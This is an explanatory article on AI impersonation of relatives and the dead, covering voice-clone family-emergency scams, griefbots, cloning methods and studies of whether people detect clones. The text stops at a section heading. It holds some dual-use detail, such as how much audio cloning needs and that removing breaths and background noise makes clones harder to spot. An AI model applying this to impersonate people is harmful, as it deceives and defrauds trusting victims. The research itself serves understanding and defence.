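# AI persuasion through impersonating trusted or deceased people

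## What AI impersonation is and how a person is copied

AI impersonation is the use of generative software to imitate the voice, face, movements or writing style of a particular person, living or dead. Some uses are ordinary, such as dubbing a film into another language in the actor's own voice. It is also used in fraud and in mourning, where the audience is someone who knew and trusted the person imitated.

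An invented scene illustrates each of these last two. In the first, a retired man answers the phone and hears a tearful imitation of his grandson's voice. His real grandson is at work and knows nothing about the call. The caller says he has wrecked the car and is in a police cell, that a lawyer will ring in a minute about bail, and pleads with him not to tell the boy's mother. The grandfather has read about calls like this, but the voice sounds right, so he goes to look for his bank card.

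In the second example, a woman writes to a chatbot as if it were her grandmother, who died three years ago. She has told the program that her grandmother sewed for a living, teased everyone and worried about money. She asks whether to take a job in another city. The program replies in the first person, calls her by a pet name and tells her to ring on Sundays, and she cries. A few messages later it uses an endearment that her grandmother would have laughed at, and the woman closes the laptop.

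The phone call is a family-emergency scam, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, or as someone holding or helping that relative, and asks for money. It is based on an example in a consumer alert from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which warns that a scammer can clone a relative's voice from a short clip of content posted online. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* lists common features of these calls, with or without a cloned voice: urgency, a plea for secrecy and, often, a fake lawyer, police officer or doctor. The call is a deceptive impersonation because the grandfather believes he is talking to his grandson.

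The woman knows she is typing to software, so this is a disclosed recreation. Her program is a griefbot, meaning a chatbot, voice or avatar that imitates a particular dead person. Researchers also call these deadbots or generative ghosts. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) describes forms ranging from plain text to speech in the dead person's voice to a simulated video call. The scene draws on a study by Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, in which 16 people chatted with a likeness of someone they had lost. One man's simulated stepfather got the background facts right but used a greeting the stepfather would never have used. The man said that once it sounded off, he "just couldn't get back into it."

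### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's capacity to reason, by misrepresenting information or by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the target is free to reject. Deception, which is deliberately causing a false belief, counts as a special case of manipulation.

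Under these definitions, the scam caller manipulates the grandfather even if he hangs up. Akbulut and colleagues call this a process harm and distinguish it from an outcome harm, such as lost money. The griefbot is harder to classify because the woman knows she is talking to an AI, yet a service could still exploit her grief, for instance to keep her paying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about the boundary between legitimate influence and manipulation. Disclosed recreations are close to that boundary.

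The elaboration likelihood model, a theory from the psychology of persuasion, may help explain why a familiar voice persuades. In *Vishing*, a survey of voice phishing, Triantafyllopoulos, Spiesberger and colleagues (2025) consider the theory promising for explaining fraud. According to the theory, people who think a message through take the central route, while people who are distracted or rushed take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as how credible the speaker seems. A grandson's voice is plausibly a very strong cue of that kind. A live call also gives the target no time to step back and lets the caller adapt to every answer.

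A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, usually made from a short recording. A deepfake is synthetic or altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) traces the word "deepfake" to the mid-2010s, when it meant pornography that used someone's likeness without consent. The meaning has since widened, and some writers now apply it to text. Under the EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Recital 134*, a deep fake resembles existing persons, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", so the term can cover a faked explosion as well as a faked person.

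### Copying a voice

Most current voice cloning is "zero-shot", meaning that the model can imitate a speaker who was not in its training data, without being retrained. *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao. One network converts a reference recording of the speaker into a series of measurements, one set for each short slice of sound. A second network, the speaker encoder, combines these into a list of 1,280 numbers, however long the recording is. This list is a numerical profile of the speaker, and the system places it before the text to be spoken.

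The generator then works much as a chatbot does, but it predicts small units of speech instead of words. At each step it estimates the probability of the next unit, p(yᵢ | x, e, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), where x is the text, e is the speaker profile and the y's are the speech units. Another module uses these units and the original recording to produce the sound. During training, the developers always took the profile from one recording of a speaker and had the model predict a different recording of the same speaker. The two recordings contain different words, so the profile helps only to the extent that it captures what stays the same across a speaker's recordings.

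The profile holds mostly timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different on the same note. Wang and colleagues note that when the software has only the profile, nothing ties the rhythm, pauses and emphasis of its output to the way the person spoke in the clip, so it supplies its own. A second method gives the model the clip and its transcript and has it continue from there. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), on a family of freely downloadable speech models, describes this method as keeping more of the speaker's prosody, meaning rhythm and intonation.

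The same report says a clone needs three seconds of audio. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), from the French developer Mistral, gives the same minimum and accepts up to thirty seconds. Systems work best with clips longer than the minimum. In tests of the Turkish-language system in *Alania-2* (2026), the score for similarity to the real speaker rose from 0.56 with five-second clips to between 0.64 and 0.67 with clips of twenty to thirty seconds, but the speech broke down with clips of a minute or more. The system accepts three seconds of audio, but its developers recommend twenty to thirty. The test covered only four speakers, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

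Copying a person's manner of speaking takes more audio than copying the timbre of their voice. *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 Chinese and English speakers, comparing each synthetic sentence with a recording of the real person saying the same words. When the same model was given between 30 seconds and 30 minutes of source audio, similarity of timbre hardly changed, but most measures of speech rate, emphasis and intonation improved and were typically best at around ten minutes. Listeners also scored how closely the prosody matched on a scale from 1 to 5. In English, an ordinary system with a ten-second clip scored 3.13, and the paper's own system with ten minutes of audio scored 3.53. A close relative might still notice the remaining difference, though the listeners in this study were comparing the speech with a recording rather than with their memory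 of someone they had known for years.

Speed also matters, because a scam call or a talking griefbot has to reply in conversation. The smaller Qwen model can start producing sound 97 milliseconds after it receives text. That figure excludes the time another program takes to generate the text.

### Copying a face

Current video generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until a clip emerges. To make the clip show one person, developers give the model pictures of that person to use at each step. *AnyID* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a single encoder compresses every reference, whether photograph or video clip, into the same internal format as the video being generated. The model receives the references alongside the noisy frames, marked as already free of noise. In training, the model learns to turn the noise into a video of the person in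 the references.

One photograph isn't enough to determine a person's likeness, because it doesn't record the face's three-dimensional shape or characteristic ways of moving. The likeness therefore slips when the head turns or the expression changes. To address this, *AnyID* accepts several pictures and clips at once. *Avatar V* (2026), a technical report from the avatar company HeyGen, conditions the model on a whole reference video. A photograph can supply skin texture and the visible geometry of the face, but talking rhythm, habitual gestures and small movements around the mouth have to come from footage. Otherwise, the model generates them without evidence of how the person moves or talks. HeyGen, which sells the product, reports that the resulting avatar is recognisable by its behaviour as well as its looks.

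Live avatars are also becoming possible. *OmniMate* (2026) presents a system that generates speech, facial expression and gesture together in real time. The paper reports the same weakness: the identity of an avatar made from a single image drifts over a long conversation.

### Copying a personality

A language model can imitate a person's conversation from little information. In the study by Manning and colleagues, each participant filled in a short form about the dead person's character and way of talking. A researcher gave the form to GPT-4, already an old model at the time, with an instruction to answer in the first person as the deceased, and then relayed the replies with light editing. The model had no letters or messages by the deceased, so it made up the rest of the conversation to fit the description.

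Richer copies draw on the person's own words. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a copy of one co-author from ten years of private messages. Before each reply, the system searches the archive for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Developers can also retrain a model on the archive, or give it interviews or survey answers. Researchers call such copies digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes them all as lossy by design, because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

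Digital twins have shown only a weak match to the people they copy. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a series of 19 studies by Peng and others, in which twins based on more than 500 survey answers per person correlated with that person's actual responses at only r = 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the tests in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), fuller profiles improved the substance of what a twin wrote but brought its style no closer to the individual's. Those twins worked from profiles, whereas an archive of someone's real messages at least contains the style to be imitated.

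The person talking to a copy can also help make it convincing. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used griefbots for at least a month. Users chose which memories to put in and left out family embarrassments. One corrected the program by telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Another attributed the program's memory lapses to his late uncle's old age. A copy that a stranger would find unconvincing can therefore satisfy a mourner who wants it to succeed. The target of a scam has no such wish, but he may also accept a flawed copy because he doesn't know there is anything to check.

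### Four separate questions

Claims about how convincing these copies are often conflate four questions: whether a copy looks or sounds real, whether people believe it is the person, whether they trust it, and whether they comply with its requests. Each question needs a different kind of study, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

In perception tests, participants hear or see a clip and say whether it is genuine or rate how natural it seems. Likeness to a particular person is a separate measure, and developers' own data show that a clone can do better on one than on the other. In the listening tests of *HeyGen Voice* (2026), one cloning mode won 63.9% of decided votes against a competitor on naturalness but only 44.9% on similarity to the original recording. It had cleaned up the audio so much that it lost the original's room sound and delivery.

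Testing whether a copy can pass for a person requires judges who know that person. Wellyanto and colleagues had friends and colleagues of the author chat by text with two hidden partners and pick the one they thought was the author. In 20 rounds, the partners were the author and software imitating the author, and the judges picked the author 13 times. In another 10 rounds, the partners were the software and a friend imitating the author, and the judges picked the software 7 times. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from chance.

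Researchers can measure how familiarity affects trust by keeping the message constant and changing only who seems to be speaking. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) had 65 followers of online creators listen to an animated character say the same sentences in a clone of the creator's voice and in a clone of a stranger's. Participants often recognised the creator, but the familiar voice did not bring their trust in the character significantly closer to their trust in the real creator. People can therefore recognise a voice without extending their trust in its owner to the character using it, at least when that character is a stiff cartoon that nobody mistakes for a human. Conversely, one of Li and Lan's interviewees felt forgiven by her AI grandmother even while saying, "I know it is not real".

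Obedience is measured by the compliance rate, though studies differ in whether they count a stated intention, a promise or actual money as compliance. In nine experiments with 10,101 people, for example, Akbulut and colleagues recorded beliefs on a 0–100 scale before and after a conversation with an AI model, then asked for a commitment in principle and finally for one involving money. These experiments did not test impersonation, but researchers use simulated scam calls to measure compliance with cloned voices in a similar way. Crime and complaint records show what people did when the stakes were real, but only in cases that victims reported.

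Even if the grandfather pays, the voice may not have convinced him. He might have paid because a supposed lawyer called and gave him an hour to find the bail money. To find out, researchers would have to tell some people the same story in a stranger's voice.

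## Whether people can tell a copy from the real person

In the first seconds of the scam call, the grandfather judged that the voice was human and that it was his grandson's. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested these two judgements separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers, each from recorded answers to two prompts. They used ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to fake President Biden's voice in a January 2024 call telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. They played clips averaging about five seconds to 604 online participants.

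In the identity test, 304 of these listeners heard pairs of clips with different words in each and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the median listener answered "same" in 100% of trials. When one was a clone, the figure was 83.3%. For two different people, paired because their voices were similar, it was 11.1%. A clone therefore passes for the original far more often than a person with a similar voice does, but nearly three-quarters of listeners heard at least one clone as somebody else. Most listeners never made that mistake with a genuine pair.

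The other 300 listeners took a naturalness test, in which they labelled one clip at a time as real or AI. They knew that some clips were AI-generated and had already heard two examples of each kind. They correctly labelled the clones 60.8% of the time and the real voices 67.4% of the time. Both rates were above chance, but 21% of listeners did no better than guessing on the clones.

### What these rates mean for someone answering a phone

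A percentage of correct answers mixes how well people hear a difference with how ready they are to call something fake. Someone who calls every voice fake will catch every clone and learn nothing. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates the two. Count it as a hit when a listener calls a clone AI, and as a false alarm when a listener calls a real voice AI. In the naturalness test the hit rate H was 0.608, and the false-alarm rate F was 1 − 0.674 = 0.326. The measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is

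d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Here z(0.608) is 0.27 and z(0.326) is −0.45, so d′ is about 0.72.

d′ can be pictured as the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of two bell curves, one for how artificial real voices sound to listeners and one for how artificial clones sound. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the listener can only guess, while at 3 they barely overlap. At the 0.72 found here they overlap heavily, and a listener who heard a real clip and a clone side by side would pick out the clone about 70% of the time.

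A person answering a phone hears only one voice and has to decide how artificial is too artificial. Being more suspicious moves that threshold but doesn't sharpen the ear. If the grandfather wants to hang up on no more than 5% of genuine callers, a d′ of 0.72 lets him catch only about 18% of clones. If he wants to catch 90% of clones, he will also hang up on about 71% of genuine callers. (Both figures assume that the two curves are equally wide and that he hears as well as the average listener in the study.)

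A listener's suspicion is less reliable when fakes are rare. Suppose that of every 1,000 distressed calls that seem to come from relatives, 10 use cloned voices. A listener who performs as the study's participants did will catch 6 of the 10 clones and reject about 323 of the 990 real relatives, so fewer than one in fifty of the rejected callers will be a fraud. The share of clones here is invented, but whenever genuine calls greatly outnumber fake ones, a feeling that the voice is slightly off is weak evidence on its own.

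A longer conversation may help people tell a cloned voice from a real one. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately, and tested this again with 25 new clips and 30 new listeners. Median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted speech, 76.7% for unscripted speech and 83.3% for clips that combined the two. The researchers treat this result as provisional because the unscripted clips also tended to be longer. They suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. On a real call, an impostor may also not know the answers.

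The cues that people say they use vary in usefulness. Listeners in the naturalness test most often named inflection, breathing and background noise. Across both tests, listeners mentioned background noise 79 times, yet noise levels had no measurable effect on how well they did. Strong and weak performers both relied on inflection, but weak performers relied on breathing as much as on inflection.

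### Convincing clones and doubted humans

Other listeners have done much worse than a d′ of 0.72. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used ElevenLabs to clone 40 speakers' voices from about four minutes of audio each. In one experiment, 50 British listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real speakers human 62% of the time. In a second, with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. The d′ values were 0.10 and 0.13, close to no discrimination. "Hyperrealistic" in the title refers to a finding that people sometimes judge AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people, which did not happen with the voice clones.

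Much of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from how the researchers prepared the sound. Lavan and colleagues used read sentences and removed breaths, clicks, hesitations and background noise from both the human and artificial clips. In the experiments by Barrington and colleagues, all listeners correctly classified six clips, all of which were real recordings with audible mouth clicks, "ums" and background noise. Editing out such details removes some of the best evidence that a speaker is human. A scammer can edit a clone in the same way before playing it, but can't remove these details from the real voices the victim hears at other times.

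Lavan and colleagues also found that whether listeners judged a real voice to be human depended on the artificial voices mixed in with it. They mixed the same 40 human recordings with either generic AI voices or voice clones. Listeners called the human recordings human 81% of the time when they were mixed with the generic voices, which sounded less natural than the clones, but only 62% of the time when they were mixed with the clones. The researchers suggest that convincing fakes made listeners second-guess real people.

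*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), a much larger study, found that people became more likely to mistake real voices for fakes over several years. In an online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements on speech from 138 systems and from real speakers. The study compared the results with a 2021 version of the game, which had 472 players and 13 systems. Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, while accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%.

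Müller and Choong's figures suggest that people have become both more sceptical and worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech, although the two researchers conclude that only scepticism has changed. Calculated from their reported rates, d′, a measure of how well players separated real from fake, fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.21 in 2021 to 0.92 in 2026. Accuracy on fakes held steady because players had become more inclined to answer "fake", which made up for the fakes being harder to hear. Players did worst on the newer commercial systems, whose fakes they caught only 61.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate that Barrington and colleagues found for their clones.

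The game also doesn't measure how far people's trust has fallen outside it. Players chose to take part, expected about half the clips to be fake and learned the right answer after each one. The fakes in 2026 were different from those in 2021, and the drop on real speech is smaller than the 19-point swing that Lavan and colleagues produced just by changing the surrounding voices. Some or all of the drop could therefore come from playing against better fakes for ten minutes. Accuracy rose modestly with practice, from 67.0% in the first five rounds to 71.0% among people who had played more than 15, though those who kept playing may have been better to begin with.

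If people do carry such doubts into ordinary life, honest speakers are harmed. Müller and Choong name journalism, court proceedings and personal calls as places where a genuine recording could lose its value as evidence, even if nobody has made a deepfake. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen describe the "liar's dividend", which means that when any recording might be synthetic, someone caught on a real one can plausibly deny it. Within families, a grandfather who has learned to hang up on tearful calls will also hang up on a grandson who really has crashed his car and is calling from a police station. Müller and Choong therefore want awareness campaigns to warn against excessive doubt as well as teach people to spot fakes.

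### Scam scripts, distraction and context

Most perception tests use neutral sentences, so they don't show whether a scammer's story changes how people hear the voice. For *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues had two American men and two AI voices deliver the opening lines of four scam calls, about a bank account, a tax problem, a lottery and a game-show prize. Each script had a calm and an urgent version, making 16 clips. The 22 listeners labelled only 37.5% of the clips correctly.

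Bhatti and colleagues overstate this result when they call it worse than chance. Listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers scored as wrong, so picking at random among the three answers would get 33%. The firmer result is that d′, a measure of how well listeners could tell AI voices from human ones, was close to zero. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. Many listeners were confident in their wrong answers, and those who had taken security training got only about 40% right.

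Listeners explained that they took "um", pauses and stumbles as signs of a human, but the researchers had written the same stumbles into every script, so the AI voices produced them too. Listeners also took a flat delivery as a sign of a machine, and some of the human readers sounded flat. Two amateurs reading scripted hesitations may well sound less natural than a real caller, so the experiment probably overstates how often people mistake humans for machines. It used generic commercial voices instead of clones of particular people, and its clips lasted no more than 15 seconds. The experiment is better evidence that the usual cues are unreliable than that scam stories make people worse at telling human voices from AI ones, because no group heard the same voices reading something harmless.

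Scam victims also rarely give their full attention to how a voice sounds. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of distraction on 30 people, using clones of four well-known newsreaders. Participants first heard a genuine sample of each newsreader. They then judged whether clips were real or cloned, some with no other task and others while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 68% without the digits and 66% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the same people heard clips over news footage that didn't show the speaker, accuracy rose to 75%.

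The digit task was too easy to stand in for panic. Only 11 of the 30 participants found judging voices easier without the task, and six found it harder without the task. The rise with video is difficult to interpret because the footage held no clue to the answer and every participant did that part last, although the researchers found no significant practice effect earlier in the session. The experiment suggests that mild distraction, such as half-watching a screen, has little effect on how well people judge voices, but fear for a relative could still have a large effect.

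*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* reports an experiment on whether context affects how well people detect synthetic speech. Its 47 participants played moderators on a social media site and marked any part of a recording that sounded artificial. Some read that a malicious group was targeting the site, and others that they were evaluating a promising new technology. Some saw pleasant pictures before each clip, and others saw unpleasant ones. Half the time, at random, the clip was labelled as coming from a verified source. None of these changes had a reliable overall effect on detection.

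Participants marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech as fake. This figure understates how much they detected, because a listener who thinks an entire clip is fake may flag only the worst few seconds. Their sensitivity was still low (d′ = 0.43), and they were more confident than their accuracy justified. They also rated the synthetic clips as more mechanical and less expressive than the real ones, including synthetic clips they had barely marked. Erscoi and Kinnunen infer that a person may feel something is off and go along with the caller anyway.

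The researchers add that the task itself required everyone to listen for fakes, so the warning about attackers could add little. A "verified source" label may reassure people much more when they have no reason to be suspicious.

### Whether knowing the speaker helps

Nearly all of these listeners were judging strangers. A grandfather has heard his grandson's voice for decades, and that kind of familiarity measurably improves recognition. For *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (2025), Kanber, Lally and colleagues recorded a friend or partner of each of 26 participants talking naturally. The participants then lay in a brain scanner and sorted new clips of three voices by speaker. They correctly identified their friend or partner 98.9% of the time, a voice they had learned in laboratory sessions 87.6% of the time, and a voice they had just met 85.4%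 of the time.

In the scans, patterns of brain activity varied more from clip to clip for the friend's voice than for the less familiar voices. Kanber and colleagues had expected the friend's clips to produce similar patterns, since they all came from one person. They take the result to mean that long acquaintance gives listeners a more detailed mental representation of a voice, including how it varies from one utterance to the next.

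All the voices in that experiment were real, and the result supports opposite predictions about clones. Someone who remembers a relative's voice in detail might notice a wrong vowel or an unfamiliar rhythm. But someone who has heard that relative shout, whisper and speak with a cold has also learned to accept a wide range of sounds as that person's voice, and may accept a slightly inaccurate clone too.

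People seem unable to tell AI-generated pictures of familiar faces from real photographs. Kramer, Jones and colleagues at Lincoln, Swansea and Ariel universities used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E to make new pictures of 100 celebrities, then adjusted the colour and sharpness to match real photographs (*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, 2025). In the main experiment, 115 people saw one picture at a time with the celebrity's name, judged whether it was real, and rated how well they had known the face beforehand. Overall, they were right 52% of the time, which is no better than chance.

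Familiarity helped them only with the real photographs. In the researchers' statistical model, accuracy on those rose from 59% for the least familiar faces to 79% for the most familiar, while accuracy on AI images fell from 34% to 29%. By the same formula as before, d′ rises only from about −0.2 to 0.25. The larger change was that people who knew a face well were more willing to call any picture of it real, because they were responding to the likeness, which the AI images also had.

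Having real photographs to compare helped people more than memory did. In another experiment, Kramer and colleagues put two photographs, labelled as real, beside each picture. Accuracy on AI images rose from 32% to 56%, though accuracy on real ones fell from 70% to 62%. When they removed the labels and asked which of three pictures was fake, if any, people found the fake in only a third of the sets that had one. The AI images were stills from an older generator. Kramer and colleagues note that familiarity has helped viewers more with deepfake videos, perhaps because sound and movement give them more to check.

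There is less evidence on familiar voices, and the findings conflict. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) played 28 Spanish listeners real and cloned interview clips of Spanish celebrities. Listeners were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. The researchers compare this with a 2021 survey of 200 people by Wenger and others, in which accuracy was about 80% for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones. Cloning has improved a great deal since then, which might explain the smaller advantage, but the studies also used different voices and methods.

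Knowing the language made a clearer difference. The same Spanish listeners scored 65.8% on Spanish clips and 55.2% on Japanese ones, which hardly any of them understood. They also did better with interviews than with audiobooks. Barrington and colleagues found a similar advantage for unscripted speech.

An earlier experiment came closer to testing whether people can recognize a clone of someone they know. In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021) cloned a university professor's voice and tested more than 100 people. On average, 37% could tell the real voice from the fake. Gohsen and colleagues, who reviewed the study, say that the participants knew the professor's voice. They also note that participants could answer "real", "rather real", "no idea", "rather fake" or "fake", so the 37% isn't directly comparable with a score on a two-way choice.

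Knowing a professor's or a celebrity's voice is very different from knowing a grandson's. People mostly hear celebrities performing, and seldom hear them frightened or half asleep. Lavan and colleagues report that people rate a clone of a voice they know more favourably the more it sounds like the real speaker, but the ratings measured trust, not whether people could tell the clone from the real speaker.

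The conditions of these tests also favour the listener more than a phone call does. Except in Barrington and colleagues' identity test, participants knew they were listening for fakes. They sat somewhere calm, could often replay the clip, and lost nothing by being wrong. Barrington and colleagues expect people who are paying less attention to the voice to be easier to fool. Unlike the participants, the grandfather can ask the caller a question. But he isn't listening for a fake, and he can compare the caller's voice only with his memory of the real one.

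## Experiments on familiar faces and trust

On a video call, the grandfather would see his grandson's face as well as hear his voice. Psychologists studied how familiar faces affect trust years before AI could copy them. Most of their experiments used a subtler method than impersonation, blending a face the viewer knew into a photograph of a stranger. They then tested whether the viewer trusted the stranger more without noticing the resemblance. If so, a familiar face can increase trust even when the viewer doesn't consciously recognise it.

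Psychologists disagree about why this would happen, and their explanations predict effects for different faces. One explanation treats resemblance to oneself as a sign of kinship. In evolutionary biology, Hamilton's rule states that natural selection favours helping another individual when r > c/b, where r is how closely the two are related, c is the helper's loss in reproductive success and b is the recipient's gain. For full siblings (r = 1/2), the gain must be more than twice the loss. An animal that could recognise relatives by sight could direct its help to them. If this explanation is right, people should trust a stranger more for looking like them, but not for looking like a film star.

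Transference is a theory from social psychology that feelings about an important person carry over to anyone who resembles them, so the resemblance can lower trust as well as raise it. A simpler theory, processing fluency, is that people take in a face more easily after seeing it often and mistake that ease for liking. If so, any well-known face should gain some trust, even a disliked one.

Most of the experiments use morphing software. The researcher marks matching points on two photographs, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and the program produces a weighted average of the two faces. People generally don't recognise themselves in a blend that is 40% their own face. Blending makes a face more symmetrical and attractive, so a fair comparison needs a second blend made with a stranger's face.

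### The viewer's own face

Lisa DeBruine, then at McMaster University in Canada, published an influential early experiment in 2002. Participants played a computer game in which they decided whether to trust a partner, and some partners' pictures had part of the participant's own face blended in. According to McMaster University's *Facing the truth*, participants trusted these lookalikes more than two times out of three and unfamiliar faces half the time. Other players, who saw the same blends but resembled none of them, showed no such difference.

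*Trustworthy not lustworthy*, from the University of Aberdeen, describes a 2005 study in which students chose which faces they found more trustworthy and which they preferred as romantic partners. Some of the pictures included the students' own features, though none of them realised it. They tended to trust these lookalikes but reject them for short-term relationships. This fits the kinship explanation better than the fluency explanation, which doesn't account for people trusting a face more but desiring it less.

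The best-designed attempt to extend the trust result failed. In *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* (Giang, Bell and Buchner, 2012), 58 German students played an investment game with 40 partners. Half of the partners' faces were blended with 40% of the student's own face, and the other half with 40% of another student's. In each round the student put 15 or 30 cents into a joint venture, and the partner either matched it or put in nothing. The game added a third to the pot and split the total equally, so the student won or lost 5 or 10 cents. Students invested no more with lookalikes (p = 0.87) and liked them no better. When they had forgotten how a partner behaved, they were no more likely to guess that the partner had been honest if it was a lookalike.

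The blending had worked. Independent raters judged the students and their blends to be more closely related than real parents and children, and the students remembered lookalikes better than other faces. The sample was also larger than DeBruine's, which Giang and colleagues give as 24 participants and eight photographs. They argue that much of the later evidence for the effect comes from tasks in which people must choose between versions of one face that differ only in whose features are mixed in. Because the versions are otherwise identical, even a faint preference decides the choice. Their own students saw 40 different faces one at a time, as people do in ordinary life, and showed no such preference.

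*Discriminating Males and Unpredictable Females* (2014) also reported a positive result but suggests a more limited effect. Participants rated faces blended to resemble them as more trustworthy than faces blended to resemble others. The gap widened as the blends became more distinctive, because trust in the other faces fell while trust in the lookalikes stayed about the same. Resemblance to oneself may therefore do more to prevent suspicion than to create trust.

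Trust may also affect how much a face seems to resemble one's own. When participants in a study by Farmer, McKay and Tsakiris (2013) played a trust game with an honest partner and a dishonest one, they came to see the honest partner's face as more like their own.

### Candidates and speakers who look like the audience

In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence* (2008), Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues blended voters' faces into pictures of politicians, with the individual voter's face making up 40% of each blend. Across three studies, they prepared images for over 1,000 Americans, according to the abstract. People from outside Florida, who knew little about the two candidates for governor there, preferred the candidate whose picture included some of their own features. In the 2004 presidential race between George W. Bush and John Kerry, the blending influenced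 independents and weak partisans but not strong partisans.

Bailenson and colleagues conclude that voters rely partly on facial similarity even in high-profile elections. Giang and colleagues are more sceptical of the same studies, noting that only one experiment found a straightforward preference for lookalikes, and that the others found effects only in particular subgroups or conditions, which did not replicate reliably. A commentary on the political science site Good Authority likewise takes the findings as evidence that a candidate's appearance can do little to sway voters. The effect was clearest when voters knew least about the candidates, which is consistent with both readings.

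According to the National Communication Association's *Are People More Easily Persuaded by Those Whose Faces Resemble Their Own?*, Adam Richards and Dale Hample photographed 94 students and several weeks later emailed them a persuasive speech about campus parking, supposedly by another student. They blended either the reader's face or another participant's into the speaker's photograph, but not enough to be recognised. The speaker argued for their own interests in some versions and for the audience's in others.

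Readers found the selfish version less persuasive than the other only when the speaker didn't look like them. Resemblance protected the speaker from a loss of influence, much as it did for the distinctive lookalikes in the 2014 study. If the result holds, it matters for impersonation, because a relative asking for bail money is also arguing in his own interest. But the result is fragile. Richards's dissertation, *Survival of the Persuasible*, covers four experiments of this kind, including one on facial similarity with 100 participants, and reports only weak support for its hypothesis.

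### A partner's face

A family-emergency scam would copy the face of someone the victim loves, so experiments on people close to the viewer are more relevant than those on the viewer's own face. In *Facial-feature resemblance elicits the transference effect*, Kraus and Chen (2010) led participants to expect to meet a stranger who looked like someone close to them. Participants evaluated the stranger as they did that person and assumed that the two shared other traits. They also described themselves more as they are around that person.

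Kraus and Chen used unmorphed photographs, which participants had earlier picked from a set as most resembling the person they had in mind. Günaydin, Zayas and colleagues (2012), in *I like you but I don't know why*, point out that people see those they love as more attractive than they are, so participants may simply have picked appealing faces. If so, the stranger's advantage could come from how the faces were selected rather than from transference.

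Günaydin and colleagues avoided that problem by making the likenesses themselves. They photographed heterosexual couples who had been together for at least a year, and two to four weeks later showed 57 of these people 24 new faces for half a second each. Twelve of the faces were made with 50% of the viewer's partner's face, and the other twelve with 50% of somebody else's partner's face. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether each person seemed trustworthy, accepting, supportive, intelligent, attractive or aggressive.

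Women judged the faces resembling their partner more favourably, by an average of 0.87 standard deviations across the six traits (d = 0.87). Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large. For men the effect was 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero. Fourteen people said that at least one face had reminded them of their partner, but the effect in women was almost as large when they were excluded (d = 0.81).

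People who were happier in their relationships favoured the lookalikes more. Günaydin and colleagues think this suggests that the faces evoked feelings about the partner in particular, since everyone in the study knew their partner's face well. They think it unlikely that people simply choose partners whose features they already like and would rate highly on anyone, but they call for a direct test. The difference between the sexes is puzzling because Kraus and Chen found none. Günaydin and colleagues speculate that men need a more obvious resemblance or a longer look.

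A written description can be enough to trigger transference. In most of the older experiments, participants read about a stranger who shared a few traits with someone they cared about. *Seeing and Treating the Out-group Like Family* used such descriptions and found that people felt and behaved more warmly even towards a member of another ethnic group. A review, *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves*, reports the effect across many kinds of relationship. Even people whose parent had abused them showed it in their facial expressions. A griefbot or scammer that reproduces someone's habits in text could therefore bring back old feelings without copying a face, although these experiments used descriptions of strangers, not imitations.

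### Hidden celebrities and the Tiger Woods scandal

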